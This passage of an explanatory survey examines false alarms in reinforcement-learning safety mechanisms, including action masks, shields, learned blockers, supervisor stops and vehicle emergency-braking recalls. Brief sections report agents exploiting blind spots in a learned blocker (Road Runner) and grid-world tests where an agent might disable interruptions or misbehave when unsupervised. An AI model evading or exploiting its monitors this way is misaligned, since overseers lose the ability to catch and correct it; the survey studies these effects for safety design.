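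The orders show how the rule goes wrong. Suppose a lost sale costs no more than storing a unit for one period, and the warehouse has 12 units in stock or on the way. The rule suggests ordering 6. Orders come in multiples of 10, so the first mask allows 0 or 10 and the second allows 10 or more. At these costs, it can be better to order nothing and risk an empty shelf. The second mask forbids this whenever the total is below 18, but the first forbids it only below 8, which may be why the second mask did more damage.

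Every result in this task combines two effects. Let ε₀ be the amount by which the unmasked agent falls short of the best possible policy after training, and εₘ the amount by which the masked agent falls short of the best policy that the mask allows. The mask improves the result when

V⋆(s₀) − V⋆ₘ(s₀) < ε₀ − εₘ

The left side is the return lost to the rule, and the right side is the improvement in learning. When lost sales were expensive, the unmasked agent could place the same orders as the masked ones but ended at 8.31 instead of 7.93. Its learning must therefore have fallen short by at least 0.38 per period, so even an imperfect rule could help. When lost sales were cheap, the unmasked agent learned smoothly, and the masks had little to improve.

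A mask that blocks some of the best actions can still help if the agent would have learned badly without it. The same mask may hold back an agent that learns better. The differences of a few percent also call for some caution, because Stappert and colleagues appear to have trained only one agent for each setting.

### Penalties that spread to the wrong states

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why unmasked agents learn so badly. Many actions are useful only in a few places. In *Craftax*, a dungeon game with 43 actions, the agent can descend only when it stands on a staircase. Everywhere else the action is useless, so training lowers its score. Because the network uses the same weights for all states, this also lowers the action's score at the staircase, which the agent hasn't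 reached yet.

They prove a limit for a simplified network whose features don't change during training. Let s* be the staircase, n the number of actions and K the total suppression so far. The probability that the agent descends when it first arrives is then at most

π(descend | s*) ≤ e⁻ᴷ / n

Each training step adds to K. The addition is larger if the staircase looks similar to places the agent has visited, if the agent still tries the action often, or if the action does much worse than the agent's average in those places. An explicit penalty makes the action do even worse, so a larger penalty speeds up the suppression.

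In *Craftax*, the probability of descending at a staircase started at 1/43, or about 2.3%, and fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames. This drop raised the average number of attempts an agent would need to discover what the stairs do from about 43 to more than 10,000. The probability stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames before recovering. With a mask that blocked invalid actions, it stayed between about 50% and 100%.

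The same thing could happen to the delivery robot. Suppose an expert correctly penalises going straight on at a hundred junctions where it leads into a wall. When the robot first reaches the junction where going straight on leads to the door, it will hardly ever try the move, because it has learned a false alarm that no expert wrote into the rules.

Designers often use an entropy bonus, a reward for staying unpredictable, to try to keep agents exploring. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the bonus guarantees a minimum probability, but this minimum can be tiny. With a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus weight of 0.01, the minimum is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

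Masks prevent the suppression, but the agent then depends on them because it never has to learn where an action is valid. To address this, Zabounidis and colleagues trained the same network to predict which actions are valid. After training, these predictions can replace the exact mask. The table gives the average return in *Craftax* for one of their three network designs.

| Training | Return with exact masks | Return after their removal |
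|---|---|---|
| No masks | – | 43.9 |
| Masks | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Masks and predictions, with extra weight on hard cases | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Masks and predictions, with extra weight on errors that change the policy | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The agents in the last two rows used their own predictions once the exact masks were gone. The kind of error mattered a great deal, because a mistake about the staircase can end an agent's progress, while one about an action it would never choose is harmless.

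The remedy only brought the agent back to about the level of one that had never used masks. Even with exact masks, the remedy's gain from 45.6 to 48.8 didn't appear in the other two network designs. The final return was only 4% lower without masks than with them, so suppression in this design mainly caused delay.

The program computed all these masks from the game's rules, so they were exact. Zabounidis and colleagues expect noisy labels to make the predictions worse. If an expert's rule supplied the labels, the network would also learn the rule's false alarms and could keep applying them after the engineers removed the rule.

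### Blocking safe actions on purpose

Some designers block safe actions deliberately, to give the agent less to explore. In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) call an action non-permissible if it can't lead to the best return. Their shield blocks every action that is unsafe or non-permissible. In theory, this doesn't lower the best return the agent can achieve, for the same reason that closing off the empty closets doesn't lower the robot's.

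In their proposal, Politowicz and colleagues assume that every unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode, so safety and return never conflict. They also limit their analysis to environments without chance events. The junction with the unseen forklifts meets neither condition, because the same move usually earns the full reward and occasionally causes an accident.

People still have to write the list of forbidden actions. For a simulated car, the rule forbade steering towards the edge of the road once the car was more than halfway from the centre to that edge. This blocked some optimal actions but did no harm, because others remained. The reward was 0 on the road and −200 off it, so every way of staying on the road was equally good, including drifting towards the edge and back. Politowicz and colleagues justify the rule by saying that such steering can't lead to the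 best return, which is too strong a claim.

The car learned to stay on the road within 40 episodes, while an unshielded learner struggled to find a solution. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, once the pole had tilted more than 3 degrees, the rule forbade moving the cart away from the direction of the fall. The shielded agent reached the best performance after 200 episodes, and the unshielded one hadn't done so after 500. In the game *Flappy Bird*, the shielded agent took 1,550 episodes and the unshielded one 1,750, a small difference that still saved more than 20 hours of computing.

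An older shield design prevented every unsafe action in *Flappy Bird*, but its agent never learned to play. That design credited the outcome to the action the agent had chosen, while the design of Politowicz and colleagues credits the action that was executed. But the two shields also used different criteria to block actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crediting.

*Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) tested hand-written safety rules, such as "don't move up if a car is directly above", in five games. One agent followed the rules only when it explored at random, and another followed them all the time. The table shows the highest reward each agent reached in 25,000 training episodes.

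| Game | No rules | Rules for random moves only | Rules for all moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

If the rules had blocked many valuable actions, the agent that always followed them should have done worse than the one that followed them only part of the time. This happened only in Frostbite, and the difference was small. But Nikonova and colleagues chose games in which a player has to stay safe to score well, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where safety and reward conflict.

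In Ms. Pac-Man, the player should normally avoid the ghosts but can sometimes eat them for extra points. An expert's rule of "never touch a ghost" would prevent many deaths, but it would also block some of the most valuable moves in the game.

### Rules that depend on reading a picture

A correct rule can still block safe actions if the system misreads the situation. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) studies this setting with puzzles such as Sudoku, in which a number may appear only once in each row and column. In the hardest version, the agent sees the board as an image of handwritten digits.

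People supply the rules in logical form, and a neural network learns to translate the image into facts such as "the top left cell contains a 4". To train the network, the system needs only a label for each move showing whether it broke a rule. The system then takes the most probable reading of the board, checks every possible move against the rules and masks the forbidden ones.

On a 5 × 5 board of handwritten digits, the learner with the mask broke the rules in 2.5% of episodes, compared with 100% for an ordinary learner. But if the network misreads a 4 as a 1, the mask forbids legal 1s in that row and column and allows illegal 4s. Han and colleagues counted the violations but not the legal moves that the mask blocked.

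The results suggest that violations don't account for all of the lost return. When the agent received the 5 × 5 board as numbers instead of images, it earned 2.7, with violations in 4.3% of episodes. With images it earned 0.8, although violations were rarer. Wrongly blocked moves may explain part of this gap, but it may also arise because good moves are harder to choose from images.

The logical rules also let the system learn more from each label. In one test, Han and colleagues trained two agents on a single forbidden move. The agent with a cost budget became less likely to repeat that one move, while their agent became less likely to make four related moves, because the same rule excluded them all. If the label had been a false alarm, it might have discouraged four safe moves instead of one. Han and colleagues leave incorrect rules to future work.

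### A fast start and a low ceiling

Most of these experiments favor methods that learn quickly, which can hide a lower final return. Suppose the delivery robot with the mask at the junction finds the detour at once and earns 63.0 per delivery. Without the mask, it averages 30 for its first 1,000 deliveries and then earns 85.7 on the short route. An experiment that stopped after 800 deliveries would show the masked robot far ahead. The unmasked robot's total return would overtake the masked robot's only after about 2,450 deliveries, so a warehouse that planned to close before then would do better with the mask.

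Several comparisons stop early in this sense. Politowicz and colleagues ended their learning curves when an agent reached its best performance. In Crossroad, the agent without rules hadn't learned to cross the road when training ended. The ceiling is clearest in the stock-keeping task because the unmasked agent learned well within the million training steps.

One way to keep the fast start is to phase out the rules of thumb. *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) divides expert rules into two groups. Acceleration rules are hints about good play, such as "move towards the nearest enemy plane". They override the agent with probability 0.8ᵗ, where t is the time elapsed, which falls to 11% by t = 10. Safety rules override the agent every time, throughout training.

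In three games, acceleration rules cut the time needed to reach a given reward by 8% to 32%. In a maze with traps, a safety rule forbade only the moves that led into a trap, and the agent never fell into one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues limited the training time in the games and didn't test keeping the acceleration rules on throughout training, so their results don't show whether phasing the rules out raised the highest reward the agent could reach.

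Someone also has to decide which group each rule belongs to, and the list of forbidden moves may not show this. A rule against going straight on at the junction should stay if the manager made it because forklifts cross there, but it should fade if the only reason was that the aisle was congested last winter.

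## Experiments with false alarms in the feedback and with corrected rules

An outdated rule about the junction raises the same false alarm on every delivery. A supervisor with a stop button errs less predictably, and may occasionally press it when nothing is wrong. Experimenters can imitate the supervisor's errors by adding false warnings to an agent's training at a known rate, then measure how much worse the agent learns.

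### Emergency stops at the wrong moment

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied agents that learn from a supervisor's emergency stops instead of a reward for the task. The agent receives −1 when the supervisor stops it and 0 otherwise. An earlier method, RLIF, trains the agent only to avoid stops, which may not be enough to teach it the task. In Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing, one supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and the RLIF agent learned to stay away from the ground.

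Their own method, RIFT, also uses a prior policy π₀ that imitates recorded landings. At each step, the agent's score is

−φ(s, a) − ω · D(π, π₀)

Here φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor stops the agent after action a. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from those of π₀. The weight ω was only 0.001, so the prior policy mainly affects the choice among actions that the supervisor accepts.

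The supervisor was a program that had access to the optimal policy and stopped the lander when an action's value fell too far below that of the best action. Pronovost and colleagues then made this program unreliable. In some runs it also stopped the lander at random during acceptable steps, and in others it failed to stop the lander during some unacceptable ones. After training, they tested the lander without a supervisor. The table gives the share of successful landings in these tests.

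| Error rate | RIFT, false stops | RIFT, missed stops | RLIF, false stops | RLIF, missed stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 66% | 66% |
| 40% | 97% | 99% | 58% | 58% |
| 80% | 92% | 99% | 47% | 31% |
| 90% | 91% | 99% | 67% | 45% |
| 95% | 85% | 97% | 38% | 53% |
| 98% | 78% | 98% | 43% | 34% |
| 99% | 61% | 95% | 59% | 20% |

The RLIF figures have margins of error of 14 to 24 percentage points, so most of their ups and downs mean little. RIFT suffered much more from false stops than from missed ones. The table even understates the difference, because the rate for missed stops applies to each unacceptable step, while the rate for false stops applies to a whole episode. If a successful landing takes T steps and each step has a probability p of a false stop, the rate per episode is

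1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step interrupts 87% of 200-step episodes. The 99% in the last row corresponds to a rate of only about 2.3% per step.

A missed stop lets the episode continue, so the agent keeps collecting data. If the supervisor misses 99% of the bad steps, the average penalty for a bad step shrinks from 1 to 0.01, but the remaining penalties are still given for bad steps. A false stop ends the episode, so the agent collects no data on what would have followed. The landing happens in the last steps of a 200-step episode, and with a 1% chance of a false stop at each step, the agent reaches the final step in only about one episode in seven.

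However, the lander was simulated, so crashes during training did no harm, and the success rates measure only how well it flew after training. On a real craft, failing to stop one dangerous action could do more harm than thousands of unnecessary stops.

The damage from a false stop also depends on how the program records it. Suppose the delivery robot goes straight on at the junction, and the supervisor stops it at A with a penalty of 1. If the program treats the stop as the natural end of the episode, going straight on is worth −1. If it treats the stop as an interruption, it adds the estimated value of A, and going straight on is worth −1 + 0.95 × 95 = 89.25. Pronovost and colleagues treated stops as interruptions. When they tried treating them as natural endings, the lander's success rate collapsed, even with no penalty for stops. But the program can only estimate the value of A if the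 robot has continued from there on some other occasion.

### Random errors and fixed errors

RIFT copes with random false stops partly because they affect all acceptable actions equally. For a single decision, its objective leads to the policy

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · e^(−φ(a)/ω)

If every acceptable action has the same probability p of a false stop, each action's weight shrinks by the same factor, e^(−p/ω). The factor cancels, so the agent chooses as it would without the errors.

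The errors from an expert's rule are the same every time, so they don't cancel out. If the supervisor always stops the robot for going straight on, the weight of that move is multiplied by e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ at ω = 0.001. The robot would take the detour even if the recorded experts had gone straight on in 999 of 1,000 deliveries.

In another experiment, Pronovost and colleagues used a supervisor whose limit on descent speed ruled out some of the expert's own landings. The RIFT agent obeyed the limit and found a new way to land, descending more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy and sometimes circling back for a second attempt. The false alarms changed the agent's behaviour but did not prevent the landing, because a slower safe landing was available. Without one, the agent would have had to accept the stops or give up the task.

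### Language models that write rules from warnings

A warning that doesn't end the episode should do less damage when it is false. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested this kind of warning with a method called EPO-Safe. A language model plans a route through a small grid world, and a monitor marks each step as dangerous or not. After three attempts, the model reviews its plans and the warnings, then writes a short list of safety rules for the next three. It has three rounds, nine attempts in total, and keeps only the rules from one round to the next.

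Some of the harm appears only in a hidden score, not in the reward that the model sees. Without false warnings, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically triggered no warnings in the last round in any of the five grid worlds. Gallego then added false warnings to 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the harmless steps. The model knew that some warnings might be false, but not how many. It still received every real warning.

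| Grid world | What the agent should avoid | Effect of false warnings on the hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch | Pressing a button that disables interruptions | None at any rate |
| Whisky & Gold | Taking an item that makes later moves random | None at any rate |
| Side Effects | Pushing a box into a corner | Falls from 43 to 35 at 10% and above |
| Absent Supervisor | Crossing a punishment tile while unsupervised | Falls from 41 to 17 at 20% and above |
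| Boat Race | Going round the track the wrong way | Falls from 20 to −10 at 5%, recovers at higher rates |

At 50% noise, the average score was 15% lower than the noise-free baseline. The reduced scores in Side Effects and Absent Supervisor equal the scores of the unsafe routes. The false warnings apparently made it harder for the model to find the real hazard among them, rather than making it too cautious.

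The experiment is too small to establish this, though. In the main experiment, which had no false warnings, the worst of three runs also scored 35 in Side Effects and 17 in Absent Supervisor. The typical score in Absent Supervisor was 25, well below the baseline of 41 used here. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore explain both drops.

To explain the odd result in Boat Race, Gallego suggests that the model may have treated each false warning as real at the 5% rate because there were so few, about three in three runs of 20 steps. At higher rates, the model detected that the warnings were inconsistent. One of its rules was to treat an action as dangerous only if a warning appeared at the same position in at least two episodes.

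How well this filter works depends on the error rate. If the model takes the same harmless step in all three episodes, the probability of at least two false warnings is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The filter alone would wrongly mark 0.7% of harmless steps as harmful at p = 5%, 2.8% at 10%, 10.4% at 20% and 50% at 50%. The good results at p = 50% must therefore have another cause. In Boat Race, for example, the model went the right way round before it had received any warnings.

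The filter also can't remove the false alarm at the junction, because the expert's rule marks the move there as unsafe in every episode. But if the monitor warned about the loading bay only when a forklift was coming, the filter could discard that correct warning, since a hazard that appears on one delivery in a hundred looks like random noise.

Gallego expects missed warnings to be worse than false ones, but leaves the question to future work. The lander results seem to conflict with this expectation, but the lander trained for 2.5 million steps, so a supervisor who overlooked 99% of the bad steps still reacted to many of them. EPO-Safe involves far less training. If its monitor missed 99% of the dangerous steps, nine visits to a hazard would produce at least one warning only about 9% of the time.

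### Blockers that imitate people

Earlier experiments used human supervisors and then trained software to replace them. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play an Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would have led to a catastrophe. A neural network called the blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then supervised the agent for the rest of its training.

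Saunders and colleagues wanted the blocker to catch every dangerous action, and accepted false alarms in return. They recommend starting with a very low threshold for the blocker's danger score, which causes many false alarms, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. The only limit on over-blocking is therefore that the agent must still be able to learn. They report no false-alarm rate.

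In Pong, the paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, the player was not allowed to shoot its own barriers. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still played well. The bottom of the screen is harmless in ordinary Pong, so under the normal rules every block in Pong was a false alarm. The Space Invaders rule also forbade a possible tactic, shooting a slit through the barriers and firing from behind it. This apparently did no harm, because the agent didn't use that tactic.

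In Road Runner, the agent had to avoid dying on the first level, where it could earn extra points by dying at the right moment. After 16 million frames, it found a way to die in the top right corner that the blocker didn't recognise. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth. A few wrong labels can therefore have a large effect when the agent gains by exploiting them.

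In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce human labelling. They collected labels while the agent planned with a learned model of its environment, then compared a blocker trained on these labels with one trained on an ordinary learner's actions. They measured each blocker's accuracy, precision and recall in a grid world where the agent had to stay out of the water. The approximate error rates in the table are calculated from these measurements.

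| Steps labelled by a person | Planning agent: hazards missed | Planning agent: safe actions blocked | Ordinary learner: hazards missed | Ordinary learner: safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 44% | 2% | 82% |
| 750 | 8% | 22% | 0% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 21% | 4% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% |

Prakash and colleagues also considered it most important to catch every unsafe action. With little data, both blockers came close only by blocking a large share of the safe actions too. About half of the test actions were unsafe, which makes false alarms look less frequent than they would be in use. In Saunders and colleagues' Pong data, only one observation in 166 was a catastrophe. At that ratio, a blocker that stops 21% of safe actions would raise about 35 false alarms for every catastrophe.

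The blocker from 1,000 steps nevertheless did more good than harm. The planning agent reached the maximum reward with or without it, but learned faster with it. With the blocker, the agent fell into the water 22 times during training, compared with 100 times without it. Those 22 accidents happened even though the blocker had missed no hazards in the test, probably because the agent later reached situations that the test didn't cover.

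### Why experience doesn't correct a block

Suppose the manager thinks the rule at the junction is equally likely to be a false alarm or a correct warning. After 1,000 deliveries by the detour, the manager has no reason to change that estimate, because the robot's records would look the same in either case. The manager may even credit the rule for the lack of accidents.

A penalty can also limit the evidence collected if the agent learns to avoid the places where that evidence would come from. In Space Invaders, the human supervisor blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier and penalised it. The agent then stayed to the left of that barrier for many episodes and never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that they would have needed 70 hours of labelling to see it shoot at the other two barriers. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in other places.

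They also give a formula for the time a person has to spend:

time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

Evidence about a rule takes longer to collect as an agent gets better at obeying it. In Pong, collecting 120 examples took about four and a half hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

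Lifting the block provides evidence about the risk, but slowly if the hazard is rare. With a collision valued at 10,000, blocking the junction was worthwhile if the risk per crossing was above 0.24%. To be 95% confident that the risk is lower than that, the warehouse would need about 1,250 crossings without a collision. If the rule is right and the risk is 1%, the first collision would come after about 100 crossings on average, and the harm would equal the loss from a false alarm over about 420 deliveries. A few dozen safe crossings aren't enough to distinguish a false alarm from a real hazard that hasn't yet caused harm, so designers have looked for other evidence.

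### Expert demonstrations

Constraint inference uses people's behaviour to infer the rules they follow. If drivers who want to deliver quickly still take the detour, the program infers that going straight on is forbidden, whereas it infers that the move is allowed if they make it. Designers can use the same idea to check an existing rule by applying the rule to recordings of experts at work, where any expert action it flags is a possible false alarm.

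Pronovost and colleagues used such recordings to write simple rules for the lander. They plotted the expert's trajectories and placed most of the forbidden regions in areas the expert never entered. These regions don't block anything the expert did, but they may still block safe actions that the expert never needed.

Demonstrations are a weak guide to rare hazards. A driver who has safely crossed the loading bay 50 times may have been lucky, in which case the recordings make a real hazard look like a false alarm. Or the driver may have looked out for forklifts that the robot can't see, in which case the crossing was safe for the driver but may not be for the robot. And if the drivers obey the manager's rule, the recordings contain no crossings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) adds that detailed demonstrations are often expensive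 and sometimes impossible to collect.

### People's preferences

Their alternative, PbCRL, asks people to compare two recorded runs and to label each as safe or unsafe. A program then learns a cost for each action such that the preferred run usually has the lower total cost C. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons:

P(run 1 preferred to run 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

Safe runs should have a total cost below zero and unsafe runs a cost above zero. The trained agent then has to keep its expected cost at or below zero.

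Li and colleagues point out that a program can rank every run correctly and still get this average wrong. Suppose nine deliveries each have a true cost of −1 and a tenth ends in a chain of collisions with a cost of 20. The average is 1.1, so the policy is unsafe. If the program has learned a cost of 5 for the tenth delivery, it ranks and labels all ten correctly, but its average is −0.4, so the policy looks safe.

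To counter this, Li and colleagues add a dead zone of width δ, so the program has to push the cost of an unsafe run above δ instead of just above zero. With δ = 2, the training rule gives a run labelled unsafe with a current cost of 1 an upward push of 0.73, compared with 0.27 without the dead zone. They prove that the dead zone gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail, and report that their method matched the true safety requirements better than earlier methods and earned more reward.

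The dead zone protects against missed hazards but can make a false alarm worse. If someone wrongly labels a safe crossing as unsafe, the program raises the crossing's cost further than it would without the dead zone, and the mistake uses up more of the cost budget.

Preferences can correct an over-broad rule if people see a run that breaks it and label it safe. But an agent under a hard block never produces such a run. PbCRL applies a cost limit instead of a block, and starts from runs that people have already compared, which could include deliveries made before the rule was added.

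Unlike accident records, people's judgements can reveal a hazard before it causes harm. A reviewer who sees a forklift pass just behind the robot can label the delivery unsafe even though there was no accident. The reviewer can't do this if the forklift is out of view. If the manager who wrote the rule also labels the runs, the labels will probably repeat the manager's mistake.

### A simulator

In a simulator, the robot can take the blocked move as often as necessary without hurting anyone. Designers can also vary one detail at a time, as Mootz and colleagues did in the maze. They can then tell false alarms from real dangers that have not yet caused harm, as long as the simulator represents the hazards correctly. If 10,000 simulated crossings end without a collision, the simulated risk of a collision per crossing is almost certainly below 0.03%.

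This does not account for forklifts that the programmers left out of the simulator. If the simulated loading bay is empty, the correct rule would look like a false alarm, and the result would seem very precise. Saunders and colleagues consider it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks, and those are also the tasks where safety matters most. Before engineers lift a rule because of a simulation, they should find out what the expert was worried about and check that the simulator includes it.

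### Relaxing the constraint where the estimate is uncertain

A designer can also loosen a rule a little without deciding whether it is wrong. Carr and colleagues did this by phasing out their shield over time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) loosen the constraint according to how uncertain the safety estimate is.

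Their shield supervises a simulated four-legged robot. Several neural networks predict whether the robot will avoid a failure such as a fall over the next few steps. The shield combines their predictions into a safety score h that gives more weight to the most pessimistic ones. It allows the score to fall only gradually towards a safety margin m:

h(next) ≥ h(now) − η · (h(now) − m)

Suppose the score is now 2, the margin is 1 and η is 0.5. The next score must then be at least 1.5. If the robot's proposed action would lead to a score of 1.1, the shortfall v is 0.4.

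A strict shield would change the action just enough to remove the whole shortfall. Ju and colleagues instead choose the action u and a slack ξ ≥ 0 that minimise

‖u − u₀‖² + λξ², subject to a·u + σξ ≥ c

Here u₀ is the proposed action, and the vector a describes how the score responds to changes in the action. The requirement on the score becomes a·u ≥ c, so the shortfall is v = c − a·u₀. The disagreement between the networks is σ, their standard deviation, and λ sets the price of slack. When there is a shortfall, the solution is

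u = u₀ + v · a / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

If the networks agree completely, σ is zero and the shield removes the whole shortfall. The more they disagree, the larger the denominator becomes and the less the shield changes the action. The table shows this for ‖a‖ = 1 and λ = 1.

| Disagreement σ | Share of shortfall removed | Correction if the shortfall stays at 0.4 | Correction if the shortfall is 0.4 + σ |
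|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The last column accounts for the pessimistic scoring, which tends to increase the shortfall when the networks disagree. For simplicity, it assumes that the increase equals σ. Under this assumption, moderate disagreement makes the shield intervene more strongly than it would if the networks agreed, and only large disagreement makes it more lenient.

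A good argument for this design is that networks disagree most where they have little data, so a low safety score there may well be a false alarm. The shield also relies on a linear approximation that becomes less accurate the more it changes the action, so a large correction based on a poor estimate could destabilise the robot. And if the robot carries out more of its own actions in unfamiliar states, it collects the data the networks lack. As the networks come to agree, the constraint tightens again automatically.

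But unfamiliar states are also where nobody has yet discovered the real hazards. In an example from Ju and colleagues, disagreement peaked just as the predicted safety dropped sharply, so the slack loosened the constraint when the robot seemed most likely to fall. The formula also sets no upper limit on the slack, so for a fixed shortfall, the correction shrinks towards zero as σ grows. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but it would be hard to justify for a robot working near a person.

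The slack can be the same for a false alarm and for a real hazard that has not yet caused harm, because both can produce the same disagreement among the networks. Only the outcomes of the relaxed actions can show which it was, and those outcomes may include an accident. The slack also doesn't correct mistakes on which the networks agree. If an expert labelled the move at the junction as unsafe in all the training data, every network would learn the same false alarm, σ would be near zero, and the shield would enforce the false alarm in full.

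The robot stayed upright more often than with an ordinary learner or an earlier type of learned shield under random action errors, pushes and uneven ground. These comparisons test the whole system, so they don't show how much the slack contributed. In a separate test of how far ahead the networks should look, 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the shield tended to become too cautious on unfamiliar ground, which reduced the return and sometimes the success rate.

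Ju and colleagues also train the robot to propose actions close to those the shield would choose. This reduces interventions, but the robot gradually stops proposing actions that the shield wrongly rejects, so these false alarms disappear from the log.

Saunders and colleagues suggest the opposite response to uncertainty: block any action that might lead to an unfamiliar state and send it to a person, who decides later whether it was safe. This can correct a false alarm without risking an accident, provided the person can recognise the hazard from the recording. The robot loses time while it waits for an answer, so the method suits only tasks where waiting is safe.

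## Records of deployed safeguards whose refusals did harm

Unlike a robot that can wait in a quiet aisle for a person's answer, a car can't simply stop on a motorway, because the driver behind may not react in time. A false alarm from automatic emergency braking can therefore injure people. The system uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision, and it applies the brakes if the driver hasn't. It works like a shield around the driver, refusing the action of driving on and braking as the fallback. If it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, it brakes on an open road.

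The danger depends largely on how much speed the car loses. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed, the front one brakes, and the second driver brakes equally hard but τ seconds later. The distance between them then shrinks by

distance lost = speed lost × τ

If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, a brief false alarm that slows the front car by 8 km/h shortens the gap by 3.3 metres, while a complete stop from 80 km/h shortens it by 33 metres. A driver following at 20 metres would have room to spare after the false alarm but would crash if the front car stopped completely. The fallback's risk r in the criterion for blocking therefore depends on the traffic behind and on how long the brakes stay on.

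### Thousands of reports and fewer than a hundred crashes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected reports of false braking in several vehicle models. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (NHTSA, 2025) gives the truck figures below, and *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (NHTSA, 2025) gives those for the Honda Insight and Passport. Hyundai supplied its own figures when it recalled its cars, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (NHTSA, 2026). Carrier Management (2024) gives the number of vehicles and reports for the largest case, the Honda CR-V and Accord.

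| Vehicles | Date of the count | Number of vehicles | Reports | Reports per 100,000 vehicles | Alleged crashes | Alleged injury incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | April 2024 | about 3 million | 2,876 | 96 | 47 | 93 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | January 2025 | 295,125 | 475 | 161 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | October 2025 | about 250,000 | 347 | 139 | 24 | 13 |
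| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | May 2026 | 421,078 | 376 | 89 | 4 | 4 injuries |

These are allegations, and a driver who complains about a false alarm may have overlooked a real hazard. Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system. But many owners told NHTSA that dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or described it as normal operation. The truck file also lists one fatal incident but gives the number of deaths as zero, so it isn't clear that anyone died.

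In the CR-V and Accord reports, injury incidents outnumber crashes by 46, so at least 46 people were apparently hurt without a collision, presumably by the sudden braking itself. A designer who counted only rear-end crashes would miss about half of the alleged harm.

About 7% of the truck reports mention a crash, compared with 2% or less of the car reports. Trucks may be more dangerous when they brake without cause, or truck drivers may report only serious events. Early counts can also be misleading. When NHTSA opened the truck investigation in May 2023, it had 18 complaints and knew of no crashes. By October 2025 it knew of 24 crashes, 21 of them from the manufacturer's records rather than from complaints to the regulator.

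### Three sources of false braking

Hyundai's braking software worked as specified. The company told the regulator that it had "conservatively tuned" the camera software, so the brakes could engage earlier than drivers expected. This is the same mistake as closing the tank's valve at 80 litres instead of 93, but unnecessary braking can cause a crash. The remedy is a software update that changes when the system brakes and how close the car may come to the one ahead.

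Hyundai began to investigate after an owner's complaint in early 2025, first reproduced the behaviour that June and decided on a recall in May 2026. It estimates that 1% of the recalled cars have the defect.

In other cases, the software applied a reasonable rule to incorrect information about the road. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a recall of more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks in November 2026. The radar software failed to save a setting and assumed the radar was farther to the left than it was. The truck could then brake for a slow or stationary object in the next lane. Paccar knew of eight reports and no injuries. Changing the braking threshold would have been the wrong repair because the error was in the measured position.

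On Freightliner and Western Star trucks, three versions of the manufacturer's own braking system produced false alarms at similar rates, while a competing system on the same models drew far fewer claims. This suggests that the system's design matters, and heavy trucks evidently don't have to brake falsely as often as these did. But the claim rates don't show whether the competing system also missed more real obstacles, as it might if it were simply less sensitive.

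False braking does not always cause crashes. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed an investigation of nearly 695,000 Teslas in July 2026 after concluding that the problem posed a low demonstrated risk. After software updates, reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first part of 2026. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) adds that these events involved cruise control and driver assistance, not emergency braking. Drivers described losing 10 to 20 mph, and no car stopped completely. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, that loss of speed shortens the gap between the cars by 7 to 13 metres.

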